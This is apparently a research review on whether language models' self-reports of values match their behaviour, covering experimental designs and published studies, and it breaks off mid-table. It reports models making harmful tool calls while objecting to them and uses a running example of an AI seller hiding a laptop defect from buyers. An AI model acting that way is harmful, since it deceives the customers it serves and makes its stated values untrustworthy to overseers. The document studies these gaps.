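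In *Lumen-bench* (2026), the statement and the action occur together. The benchmark records whether models call software tools in ways that cause harm. Of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, 8.57% combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. The share was 50.37% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.03% for GPT-4.1. Objecting to an act evidently doesn't always stop a model from carrying it out. But these figures exclude cases in which a model objected and made no call, where the objection could have worked. To estimate the effect of objecting, a researcher would have to prevent some models from objecting and compare how often they and the other models made the call.

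## Whether acting first changes what a model says about itself

To test the reverse order, a researcher would have the model sell the laptop first and then ask how much it values honesty. In the best-known experiment on acting first, a model wrote an essay and then gave its opinion of Vladimir Putin, rather than describing one of its values.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr and colleagues ran their first study in October 2024 on the ChatGPT website, with memory switched off. They told GPT-4o that they were preparing materials for a future experiment and needed an essay of about 600 words on whether Putin was a good or a bad leader. They said it could "freely choose" a side, but added that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other. They collected 50 essays for Putin and 50 against him. In another 50 conversations, the model wrote about the normal distribution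 in statistics.

GPT-4o then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers instructed it to ignore the previous task and draw on its broad knowledge. To keep the four ratings from influencing one another, they copied each conversation after the essay and asked for one rating in each copy. They ran the three kinds of conversation in sets, each set on one day and in one account, because GPT-4o's ratings had seemed to vary between days and accounts in pilot runs.

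The ratings were much higher after an essay supporting Putin than after the statistics essay (*d* = 2.16) and much lower after an essay opposing him (*d* = 1.80). The average ratings after the two Putin essays were 3.78 standard deviations apart, so the two sets of ratings hardly overlapped.

The second study had 900 conversations and varied whether the model was offered a choice of essay. Half of the conversations used the same offer as before. In the other half, the prompt specified which essay the model "must" write and ended with a sentence beginning "I insist". The table gives the average rating in each condition, in standard deviations from the average of all 900 conversations.

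| Essay | Ordered | Given a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as an effect size (*d*) | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Essays that GPT-4o was told to write moved its ratings of Putin about three quarters as far as essays it chose to write. Measured from the matching group that wrote the statistics essay, choice added about the same amount to the shift in each direction, 0.29 upward and 0.27 downward. Choice appears to matter more for pro-Putin essays in the raw ratings because offering a choice also slightly raised the ratings after the statistics essay, so it seems to have made GPT-4o rate Putin a little higher whatever it wrote.

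GPT-4o sometimes described Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then rated him 3.5. The researchers had not planned for this and decided afterward to combine the words with the numbers. The extra effect of choice was statistically significant in both directions whether they used the words, the numbers or the combination, as long as they compared each group with its matching statistics group.

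### How large the effect is

Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by the standards of research on people. In the large replication with students, arguing for higher fees had an effect of *d* = 0.26, and GPT-4o's differences from the statistics group after a chosen essay were seven to eleven times as large. But *d* depends on the spread within each group. The students' spread includes differences between thousands of people with their own politics, while GPT-4o's comes only from repeated runs of one model and is small. The same movement on the scale therefore gives a larger *d* for GPT-4o.

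Scale points allow a fairer comparison. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write for him than after choosing to write against him, and his effect on Russia two points higher. If each essay accounted for about half of each gap, one essay moved a rating by 0.75 to 1 point, or 13% to 17% of the seven-point scale's range. The students' ratings moved by 0.46 points on a nine-point scale, about 6% of its range. GPT-4o's ratings therefore moved perhaps two or three times as far as the students', which is still a substantial shift for a model told to ignore what it had just written.

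The researchers got the same result with essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt, according to the Harvard Gazette, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to Putin.

### Why the extra effect of choice matters

Context conditioning predicts the shift after an essay the model was ordered to write, because the context contains six hundred words of praise and the model continues in the same spirit. Lehr and colleagues accept this as a likely cause of part of the effect. They interpret the rest as self-consistency, because having chosen the topic would make no difference to a model that merely continued the essay's tone.

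GPT-4o may have written better essays when it had a choice, which could explain the effect of choice. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 essays about Putin on qualities such as clarity and how favorable they were to him, and adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect. This makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, but that conclusion depends on Claude's ratings capturing whatever in an essay might have influenced GPT-4o. A stricter check would take an essay GPT-4o wrote when it had no choice and insert it after the prompt that offers a choice, so that both conversations contained the same essay.

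Even if the essays were equivalent, ordinary text prediction could produce an effect of choice. Someone who chose to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone whose employer demanded it. A model that has learned this about human writers will predict a higher rating of Putin from the writer who chose, much as Bem's outsiders did with the students paid $1. This explanation involves no drive to be consistent, but it is incompatible with the strict form of context conditioning because the model must keep track of who wrote what and why.

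GPT-4o may also have shown the choice effect because it recognized the experiment and reproduced its famous result. Lehr and colleagues copied the offer of a choice from standard dissonance experiments, which were probably described many times in the model's training data. GPT-4o behaved more like the participants in that older literature than like the students in the large replication, for whom choice made no difference. An unfamiliar cover story, with no mention of essays or of needing more of them on one side, would make the model less likely to recognize the experiment.

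### The published objection and the reply

Cummins and colleagues published their objection in August 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had also published the original study. They repeated the first study three times. In each version, either GPT-4o wrote the essay, as before, or the user's message contained it. They ran one version on the ChatGPT website and another through OpenAI's API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text and labeled each part as written by the user or the model.

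GPT-4o's ratings moved in the essay's direction in every version, so an essay can influence a model that did not write it. But Cummins and colleagues did not vary whether GPT-4o had a choice, so they did not test the finding that Lehr and colleagues consider most important. The similar results may also have different causes. GPT-4o may be going along with the user when it is given an essay, and staying consistent with its own words when it writes one.

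In the abstract of *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they have new data that "invalidate" their critics' evidence, but they don't describe the data there. They also deny treating GPT-4o as a person. To answer the objection about authorship, new data would have to show that GPT-4o shifts more after its own essay than after an identical one by someone else. A stronger test would also vary choice for both kinds of essay. If choice mattered only when the model had written the essay, a general sensitivity to wording would be a much less convincing explanation.

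Both teams found that an essay in the context shifts GPT-4o's opinion, and neither thinks the model feels discomfort. They disagree about whether the model treats an essay differently when it has chosen to write it, and the evidence on this question comes from only one model, from 2024.

### Newer models in the classic experiments

No one appears to have published a repeat of the choice experiment on a model from 2026, so it is unknown whether current models would respond as GPT-4o did. There is reason to doubt it, because *Beyond Sycophancy* found that telling a model that a moral position was its own earlier judgment had a much smaller effect on newer models than on GPT-4o.

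In the closest recent work, *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), language models played the participants in three classic experiments on people, including Festinger and Carlsmith's dull-task experiment. The researchers turned three psychological theories into reasoning procedures for the simulated participants to follow: dissonance, self-perception, and a theory that people change their minds to protect their view of themselves as moral and competent. They also included a simulated participant with none of these procedures.

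The plain participant did not change its attitude in any condition of any experiment. So a language model that acts out a dissonance experiment doesn't automatically produce the textbook result, which is some evidence against the idea that GPT-4o was only repeating what it had read. The result doesn't contradict the one from GPT-4o, because playing a student who turns pegs is a different task from writing an essay and then giving an opinion. Any change in the other participants is weak evidence of what models do by themselves, because the researchers had supplied the reasoning.

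### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng and colleagues tested newer models than GPT-4o, though most are now more than a year old, and measured actions as well as opinions. They asked each model a question, gave it a task, and asked the question again. For example, they asked whether it supported a ban on single-use plastics, then had it choose between plastic and other utensils by calling a software tool. Another model judged which view the choice reflected.

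Four kinds of activity came between the two measurements. In debates, two models from different companies each took a side on a moral dilemma or on whether to comply with a risky request, and argued for ten rounds. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as presenting facts. In the other two activities, which concerned politics, the models either read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched the figure on the web and wrote a report. The table shows how often the second measurement differed from the first for the four models that did all four activities. Stated beliefs are before the slash and behavior is after it.

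| | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |

In a debate, a model writes its own arguments but also reads ten rounds of its opponent's, so the design can't fully separate the effect of acting from the effect of reading. For the risky requests, Geng and colleagues picked cases in which one model had complied and the other had refused, so each model probably argued for the view it already held. If so, its own arguments should have kept it from changing its view, and its opponent's must have caused the change. In the essay study, by contrast, GPT-4o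 read only its own arguments.

Comparing debate with persuasion doesn't show whether arguing a position affects a model's stated belief. GPT-5 changed its stated belief more often when another model tried to persuade it than when the two debated, which is what we would expect if arguing its own side helped it resist. But DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its belief less often under persuasion, and GPT-OSS-120B changed its belief equally often in both conditions. The persuader's strategy also differed between the conditions, which could account for any of these results. A researcher could isolate the effect of writing the arguments by giving a finished debate to a fresh copy of the model, with both sides credited to other models, and comparing its answer with that of the model that took part.

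Models can change their stated beliefs without writing any arguments. In the reading condition, xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political beliefs. Researching a figure and writing a report changed stated beliefs less often than reading did in all six models tested, so writing that isn't meant to argue for anything doesn't seem to have much influence. But the reports also drew on short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, which may be the main reason they changed beliefs less often.

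Geng and colleagues also blanked out the sentences most closely related to each political question. For a selection of conservative works and questions, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time after reading the full text, and just as often with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. For progressive works, the rate fell from 70% to 53%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose in one case and fell in the other. At least some of the influence therefore comes from a text's general slant. By the same logic, writing an evasive sales pitch might change how a model describes its values, even if the pitch never mentions honesty.

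Part of these shifts may also be chance. A model that supports a plastics ban in 90% of fresh runs would give two different answers 18% of the time if a researcher just asked twice (0.9 × 0.1, doubled because either answer can come first). The main results include no condition in which the models answered again after doing nothing, or after an unrelated task. GPT-5's figure of 1.7% after research suggests that its answers to the political questions were very steady. But the debates used other questions, some chosen because models disagreed about them, so those answers may have been less settled from the start.

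### When a choice only reveals a preference

An unsteady first answer causes a subtler problem when the model chooses how to act. In 1956, Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, ran the first experiment in which people rated household objects, chose one of two to keep, and rated them all again. People usually rated the object they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. For five decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

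In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the same pattern appears when nobody changes their mind. Selinger and Tapp (2018) describe their argument in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Suppose a person ranks a toaster seventh and a hairdryer ninth, then picks the hairdryer. Because ratings are imprecise, the choice is evidence that they already liked the hairdryer more than the first ranking indicated. When they rank the items again, the new ranking will tend to agree with the choice even if their preferences haven't changed.

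The used-goods shop example can show the same thing with made-up numbers. Suppose a researcher tests 100 sellers, all based on one model but with different system prompts. Fifty lean toward honesty. When asked whether honesty matters more to them than a sale, they say yes 80% of the time, and they disclose defects 80% of the time. The other fifty lean toward selling, and both of their figures are 20%. Every measurement uses a fresh context, so nothing a seller says or does can affect what it says later.

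The researcher takes only the sellers that first said no, hoping to compare sellers with the same starting point.

| Sellers that first said no | Leaning toward honesty | Leaning toward selling | Total | Say yes the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the defect | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Hid the defect | 2 | 32 | 34 | 8 (24%) |

Sellers that disclosed the defect are now about twice as likely to say that honesty matters more. By construction, disclosing had no effect on them, even though it looks as if it made them value honesty. The difference appears because the first answer was a poor guide to what each seller was like, and the choice to disclose or not gave further evidence of it.

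Assigning the act removes the difference. If the researcher orders a random half of these 50 sellers to disclose the defect and the other half to hide it, each half contains about five sellers that lean toward honesty and twenty that lean toward selling, so 32% of each half say yes. Any difference beyond chance would have to come from the act or the order. This is why Selinger and Tapp say that the artifact affects only free-choice experiments, not those in which researchers decide which essay a person writes. Lehr and colleagues also avoid it, because their "free choice" came with a clear request for one side.

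Chen and Risen used another solution that keeps the choice free. They had a control group rank the objects twice before choosing. The choice could not have influenced either ranking, so any shift toward the chosen object had to be an artifact. The shift was only slightly larger in the ordinary group, which chose between the two rankings, and this gave dissonance theory little support. A researcher could likewise ask some sellers the value question twice, run the sale afterward, and sort the answers by what each seller did.

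Selinger and Tapp show that a control group isn't always necessary. If everyone chooses between the same two objects, picked in advance, and nobody changes their mind, the two rankings are draws from the same distribution, so the expected movement between them is zero. The researcher's mistake in the shop was to select sellers by their first answer. Among all 50 sellers that disclose the defect, 68% say yes before the sale and 68% say yes after it.

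The problem arises only when there are lasting differences between the things a researcher compares, such as models, system prompts or scenarios. It does not arise in this form when one model is run repeatedly from the same prompt. But researchers often pool many scenarios to get enough data. If a seller readily discloses a cracked screen but rarely mentions a weak battery, its statements about the two cases will probably differ in the same way, and the runs in which it disclosed the defect will more often involve cracked screens.

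### Drift after an unrelated conversation

An earlier conversation that has nothing to do with values can also change a self-report. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 language models a standard psychological questionnaire that ranks ten personal values, such as benevolence, security and power. Before each of the 40 items, the model had a short conversation with a copy of itself playing a human user. The topic was grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. Each item followed its own copy of the conversation, so the answers could not influence one another.

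The researchers then compared the ranking of the ten values after one topic with the ranking after another. They averaged the correlation over all pairs of topics, so a score of 1 would mean the same order every time. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the steadiest at 0.84. Meta's LLaMa-2-70b-chat scored 0.47, and the version without chat training scored 0.17. Every model trained as an assistant was steadier than the version without that training.

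The models were less consistent when they played characters. The researchers had them act as 60 figures from Tolkien's books and checked whether the characters kept the same ranking on values such as benevolence and tradition after conversations on different topics. The highest correlation between rankings was 0.43, and it fell as conversations grew longer. For example, Gandalf might rank above another character on benevolence after a joke and below that character after a chat about chess.

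These figures measure how much reported values differ between topics, not how far any conversation moved a model from its answers in an empty context. Random variation in the answers also lowers the correlations. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones may be much steadier. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* argues that this is still not guaranteed, because most robustness tests only reorder the answer options or rephrase the instructions, without changing the surrounding situation.

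If talking about chess can reorder a model's stated values, a change after a dishonest sale may not be caused by the dishonesty. To check, the experiment needs a control task of about the same length with no ethical content, such as describing a laptop that has no defects. Lehr and colleagues used the essay on the normal distribution as this kind of control.

### From opinions to self-reports

A rating of Putin and a view on plastics are opinions about the world, not reports about the model itself. The difference matters because an essay in favor of Putin contains reasons to think well of him. GPT-4o could have raised its rating because those reasons were in its context, whether or not it inferred anything from having written them. A model that hides a battery defect during a sale hasn't written anything about whether honesty is important. To change its self-report, it would have to draw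 a conclusion about itself from what it did, or carry over the tone it used in the sale.

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, for instance by having a model perform or avoid an honest act, chosen or assigned, and then asking about its own honesty. Kovač and colleagues measured stated values, but after small talk. Geng and colleagues measured opinions after debates and reading.

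Blandfort and Pawar found that what models say about themselves is mostly a general theory of how AI behaves. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behavior just as well as its answers about itself. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior better (0.35 on the researchers' measure) than its own answers did (0.24). If a self-report contains so little about the particular model, one sale may change it only slightly.

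The opposite is also possible. Like the people in Bem's theory, a model without firm information about itself might rely heavily on the one example of its behavior in its context. It might reread the sale and correctly report that it didn't mention the battery. Its self-report would then be more accurate than before, and a researcher who treated every change as contamination would discard the better measurement.

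A researcher could help distinguish these cases by asking the model after the sale, in separate branches, how often it would disclose a defect and how often a capable AI agent would. If both answers fall after a dishonest sale, the sale has probably changed what the model says about sellers or AI in general. If only the first falls, the model has taken the sale as evidence about itself. Both branches also need a fresh baseline, because Blandfort and Pawar found that on harmful behaviors models already describe themselves more favorably than a generic agent, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

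The wording of the self-report matters as well. Researchers can't check an answer to "How important is honesty to you?" against later sales, so a lower answer after a sale could mean that the model has learned something about its behavior or that it is making excuses for it. If they instead ask "How often would you tell a buyer about a hidden defect?", they can compare the answers given before and after a sale with the 60% disclosure rate in fresh contexts and see which is closer.

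## What same-context and fresh-context pairing can show

Separate conversations suit a company that interviews a model before release to learn whether its answers predict how it will treat customers who never saw the interview. When a buyer asks a seller about hidden defects and wants to know whether the seller will keep the promise it gives in reply, a single conversation is the better test.

### The case for separate conversations

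In fresh contexts, the value question and the sale can't influence each other. The laptop seller promises disclosure in 90% of runs and discloses in 60% of sales, and this 30-point gap must then come from the model and its prompts.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, with their choices in specific situations, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve. They write that anyone making this comparison on a chat website needs a "cold start" for each prompt, because a model with its earlier answer in context often tries to stay consistent with it. They give this as a reason for their method, not as an experimental result.

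Their way of measuring the gap also depends on keeping the two sides apart. They phrased each general question in ten ways and counted how often the model chose a given principle. They then counted how often it chose the option that fits this principle in the specific situations. The simplest of their measures is the absolute difference between the two rates:

*D* = | *P*(principle in the situations) − *P*(principle in general) |

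For the laptop seller, *D* is |0.60 − 0.90|, or 0.30. Across the 23 general questions, *D* averaged 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. *D* depends only on two rates, so it doesn't matter which answer came from which run.

A researcher can also reuse measurements taken in separate conversations. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting a model's behavior against one set of test results. If they had questioned the model in the same conversation as each test, they would have had to rerun the tests for every method that uses questions, including tests in which a model works as an agent for up to 40 steps.

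### The case for one conversation

In ordinary use, models often write about a task before they act on it. A customer-service model explains the refund policy and then decides on a refund. A coding agent writes a plan and then edits the files. The earlier statement is still in the model's context when it acts, whereas a fresh-context test removes it. If the self-consistency account is right, such a test will understate how closely models' actions match their statements in ordinary use.

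A same-context test is more realistic the more often real users ask the model about its values. Suppose a seller discloses in 60% of sales when the buyer doesn't ask about its values and in 75% when the buyer does. If one buyer in twenty asks, the overall rate is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 75%, or about 61%. A researcher who asked before every sale would report 75%.

A same-context test comes closest to deployment when it uses a question that customers ask, at the point where they would ask it. Blandfort and Pawar's basic question begins "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you", and few buyers would phrase a question to a shop assistant that way.

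### How much agreement to expect

With both measurements in one conversation, a researcher can check in each run whether the model did what it said. In fresh contexts, no answer belongs to any particular sale, so a comparable figure has to come from matching answers and sales at random. A match counts as agreement if the model said yes and disclosed, or said no and hid the defect. For the laptop seller, the expected agreement is:

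0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

Now let the question come first in the same conversation. The model still says yes in 90% of runs, but it discloses in 80% of the sales that follow a "yes" and in 30% of those that follow a "no". The overall disclosure rate and the agreement are:

disclosure = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%

agreement = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 79%

Agreement has risen by 21 points, but only part of the rise comes from the model following its own answer. The model now discloses more often, and because it nearly always says yes, that alone produces more matches. If it disclosed in 75% of sales regardless of its answer, agreement would be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. So 12 points come from the higher disclosure rate, and the other 9 come from the model following the particular answer it gave.

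A short formula gives those 9 points directly. If *p* is the share of runs in which the model says yes, *a* the disclosure rate after "yes", and *b* the rate after "no", then:

extra agreement = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 9 points

The same 50-point difference between *a* and *b* would add 25 points of agreement if a model said yes half the time, but none if it always said yes. Even a seller that did exactly what it said in every run would gain only 18 points if it said yes in 90% of runs. Agreement scores are therefore hard to compare between models that say yes with different frequency, and a researcher should also report the rates after each answer.

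In fresh contexts, agreement can be higher for the less accurate self-report. If a seller says yes in 60% of runs and discloses in 60% of sales, its self-report matches its disclosure rate exactly. But its expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, which is lower than the overconfident seller's 58%.

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The study gave 12 models 1,225 pairs of questions. One question in a pair might ask whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the other what the model would do as a summer camp counselor planning activities. Meta's Llama-2-7B picked matching options in 50% of pairs and its chat version did so in 49%, about what random choice would produce.

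The two models reached these agreement scores in different ways, which the scores alone don't show. Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave the options in the two questions of each pair, on a scale where 1 means identical. The base model scored 0.96 and the chat version 0.56. The base model's probabilities were similar in both questions, but it had no strong leaning, so its selected answers often differed by chance. The chat version's probabilities differed much more.

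### Why a model's first answer acts as if randomized

People who say they would disclose a defect probably differ from people who say they would not. They may be more honest or need money less, and these differences remain when they sell something. Comparing the two groups' sales therefore mixes the effect of giving an answer with the effect of these existing differences. An experimenter would have to assign the answers to isolate their effect.

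Repeated runs of a language model from one fixed prompt don't have this problem, because every run starts with the same parameters and text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, perhaps 90% for "Yes" and 10% for "No", and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Before that pick, the runs that produce "Yes" are no more honest than the runs that produce "No".

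The model also carries no hidden state from the answer into the sale. Software may store intermediate calculations to save time, but these depend only on the text. Once the model has answered, the two kinds of run therefore differ only in what it wrote. The random draw works like an experimenter's weighted coin that lands on "yes" nine times in ten, so the difference between 80% and 30% disclosure is an effect of the answer.

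When the model gives a longer answer, the measured effect is that of the whole reply. "Yes, because a buyer deserves to know" contains a reason as well as a promise, and "Yes, if the buyer asks" contains a condition. A researcher who sorts replies into yes and no can measure the average effect of the replies in each group, but can't tell whether the promise, the reason or the tone caused it.

This comparison also doesn't measure the effect of asking, because every run in it contains the question. Measuring that effect requires sales without the question, where the disclosure rate is 60%. The question followed by a "yes" raises the rate by 20 points, and the question followed by a "no" lowers it by 30. The model answers "yes" 90% of the time, so asking raises the rate by an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 points.

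The model's answers also have to vary. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces variation, and at zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Blandfort and Pawar used a temperature of zero for their prediction questions, and Mahajan and colleagues also removed randomness from their models' answers. That is sensible for comparing separate measurements, but not for comparisons within a conversation, which need different answers. Even with more randomness, collecting 100 "no" answers from this seller would take about 1,000 conversations. Inserting a "no" takes fewer conversations, but a model may treat inserted words differently from its own.

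### When the argument fails

The argument requires every run to start from the same prompt. Suppose half the runs use a system prompt that stresses honesty, and the model says yes in 98% of them and discloses in 80%. The other half use a prompt that stresses sales, and the model says yes in 82% and discloses in 40%. Under either prompt, the model's answer doesn't affect whether it discloses. Yet in the pooled runs, the model discloses in 62% of sales after a "yes" and 44% after a "no". The 18-point difference comes entirely from the prompts, because the honesty prompt makes both a "yes" and a disclosure more likely.

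Researchers vary prompts mainly to check that a result doesn't depend on one wording. Han and colleagues ran personality questionnaires and behavioral tasks under three system prompts and three temperatures, with three runs of each combination. Temperature can cause the same problem as wording, since it changes how predictable both the answer and the action are. Han and colleagues allowed for differences between prompts and temperatures in their statistical analysis. A simpler remedy is to compare "yes" runs with "no" runs separately for each prompt and temperature, and then average the differences.

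Pooling results from different models creates the same false association if some models both promise and disclose more than others. A single model can also behave differently across settings or versions. Blandfort and Pawar treated the same model with and without extra reasoning as two separate models and did not mix their results. If a company updates a model during an experiment, the runs before and after the update may also need to be separated.

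Written reasoning also complicates the argument. Before answering, the seller might write that a buyer would be furious to discover the fault later. That thought could lead to the "yes" and, if it stays in the context, could also make disclosure more likely by itself. With the random draw, researchers can still measure the combined effect of the reasoning and the answer, but not the effect of the answer alone. If the software removes the reasoning before the sale, the reasoning can affect the sale only through the answer, and the original argument holds again.

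Discarding runs afterward can also spoil the comparison. For example, some sellers may refuse to continue with the sale, and refusals may be more common after a "no". Dropping those runs would leave two groups that differ in more than the answer.

### Branching a conversation

Branching makes these comparisons more precise because it lets a researcher reuse exactly the same opening. For the laptop sale, it works as follows:

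1. Write the system prompt and any opening messages, and save the conversation at that point.
2. Start the sale from some copies without asking about disclosure.
3. In other copies, ask the question, let the model answer, and save each conversation immediately after the answer.
4. Copy each of these saved conversations several times and run a sale in every copy, starting with the same message from the buyer.

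With 100 answers and 20 sales from each, the researcher has 2,000 sales that follow the question. The researcher subtracts the disclosure rate in the unasked copies from the average rate in these sales to estimate the effect of asking the question and letting the model answer as it normally would. In the example, the estimate is 75% minus 60%, or 15 percentage points. It includes any position effect, unless the unasked copies contain an unrelated exchange of similar length before the sale.

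The repeated sales also show whether the wording of an answer matters. One "yes" might lead to disclosure in 19 of 20 sales and another in only 12, a difference that a single sale after each answer would not show. However, 20 sales from one answer all test the same text, so they provide less information about the question's average effect than 20 sales from 20 different answers. To estimate that average, it is better to collect many answers and run fewer sales from each.

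Branching can also combine some of the advantages of both pairings. The researcher copies a sales conversation just before the buyer asks about the laptop's condition, puts the value question in the copy, and lets the original continue. The model reads the same realistic history in both branches, but the question can't affect the sale, and the rest of the sale can't affect the answer. This shows what the model would say about disclosure at that moment, but not whether saying it would change what the model does next.

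In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, the model plays an airline agent with tools that change a reservation database, while another model plays the customer. To branch a test like this, a researcher would have to restore the database to its earlier state for every copy. The simulated customer also should not be able to read the value question. If a simulated laptop buyer had just read an exchange about hidden defects, it might ask about the battery, and disclosure would rise because the buyer's behavior had changed.

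### What separate conversations leave open

Fresh-context tests can't show whether a model keeps its word within a conversation, because the model can't see what it said earlier. The seller might keep almost every promise it can reread, despite its 30-point gap. A self-report that predicts poorly in fresh contexts might still work as a commitment, like the predictions Sherman called "self-erasing".

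Answers and behavior may also agree across fresh contexts because the model knows how AI systems generally behave. Suppose an AI seller says it would usually mention a cracked screen but often leave out a weak battery, and its sales follow that pattern. It may be drawing on knowledge of itself, or it may know that most AI sellers mention visible faults more often than hidden ones, in which case another model could have made the same prediction.

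Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to tell these explanations apart. Each evaluation had several conditions, such as exam subjects or workplace scenarios, and the model predicted how often it would show the tested behavior in each. Their main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means the predictions have no linear relationship to the behavior.

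They varied how much information the model received and whom the question was about. The table gives the average correlations. "Other models" means the average of other models' answers about themselves, except in the middle row, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the tested model's record.

| Information given | Model about itself | Model about capable AI agents in general | Other models |
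|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models predicted their behavior better when they had more information, but asking about the model itself gave no advantage in any row. With the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The 0.35 for other models overstates their advantage, because averaging many answers cancels some errors. A fairer comparison correlated each model's answers with its own behavior (0.27) and with each other model's behavior (0.25).

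The best predictor of a model's behavior was the average measured behavior of the other models, which did not require asking the model anything. The correlation was 0.53. On exam accuracy, this average accounted for nearly all of the predictable variation, so each model had little to know that was specific to itself. In the airline tests, models differed greatly from one another, so a lack of model-specific behavior can't explain their poor predictions. The difficulty of forecasting a long exchange from its opening may be part of the reason.

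The study leaves open whether models have some knowledge of themselves. When models saw the exact items, their predictions correlated slightly with their own behavior (0.12) after accounting for other models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could still come from a general ability to read the items. Larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not give detectably better self-reports from a description than smaller ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Some of the larger models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. The researchers also tested reasoning only at a low setting.

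The middle row of the table shows that seeing its own record improved a model's predictions, but Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same record. So if a seller describes itself more accurately after rereading an earlier sale, the improvement may come from information that any reader of the transcript would have.

Four models trained on their own records learned to predict some of their behavior better, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of behavior or question.

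Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, provide separate evidence that models closely resemble one another. They gave ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, a standard questionnaire on ten values. They also had the models choose between actions in 3,000 scenarios based on Reddit requests for advice. Each action reflected one of the values, so the choices produced a second profile for each model. The correlation between these second profiles was 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models.

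The models' questionnaire answers correlated with their choices at 0.32 on average. The models chose so similarly that one model's questionnaire would have predicted another model's profile about as well as its own, so even a much higher correlation would not have shown self-knowledge. But the profiles average over thousands of choices, so models may still differ in individual cases. To show that a seller's self-report is about that seller, a researcher has to find that it predicts the seller's behavior better than it predicts other models' behavior.

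### What one conversation leaves open

If a researcher always asks before the sale and finds 75% disclosure, that may be the seller's stable rate, or the question may have raised it from 60%. To tell these apart, such an experiment, like the study by Kang and colleagues, needs a group that is not asked the question.

High agreement doesn't make that group unnecessary. If a model playing a seller always promises to disclose and always does, agreement will be 100% whether the promise influenced the sale or the model would have disclosed anyway.

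The pairing can also distort comparisons between models and people. Huang and colleagues had 47 people complete the value questionnaire and then choose actions in more than 100 scenarios. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. But the people could remember their questionnaire answers, while the models answered each query independently, without access to theirs. Some of the difference may therefore come from memory rather than a closer link between values and choices. Including each model's completed questionnaire in the context before the scenarios would make the comparison fairer.

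### Which pairing published studies used

Some studies don't state clearly which pairing they used, even when the meaning of the result depends on it. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 25 models rate their agreement with statements about the advice they give. The models then advised users in scenarios built from those statements, such as one in which a user must decide whether to book a trip in a sale that ends in five minutes. The researchers compared the self-ratings with the advice only in scenarios on which people were divided. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

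If the models gave their ratings earlier in the same conversation, this would show that they failed to act in line with ratings they could still read. If the ratings came from separate conversations, it would show only that the ratings predicted the models' behavior poorly. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe their tests as "single-turn interactions", which suggests separate conversations, but they don't say so directly.

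The table lists the pairing used in eight studies that compare what models say with what they do. The last, by Kang and colleagues, is the study of agents whose operators replace the underlying model.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | General principles and choices in specific situations | Fresh contexts, with a stated reason |
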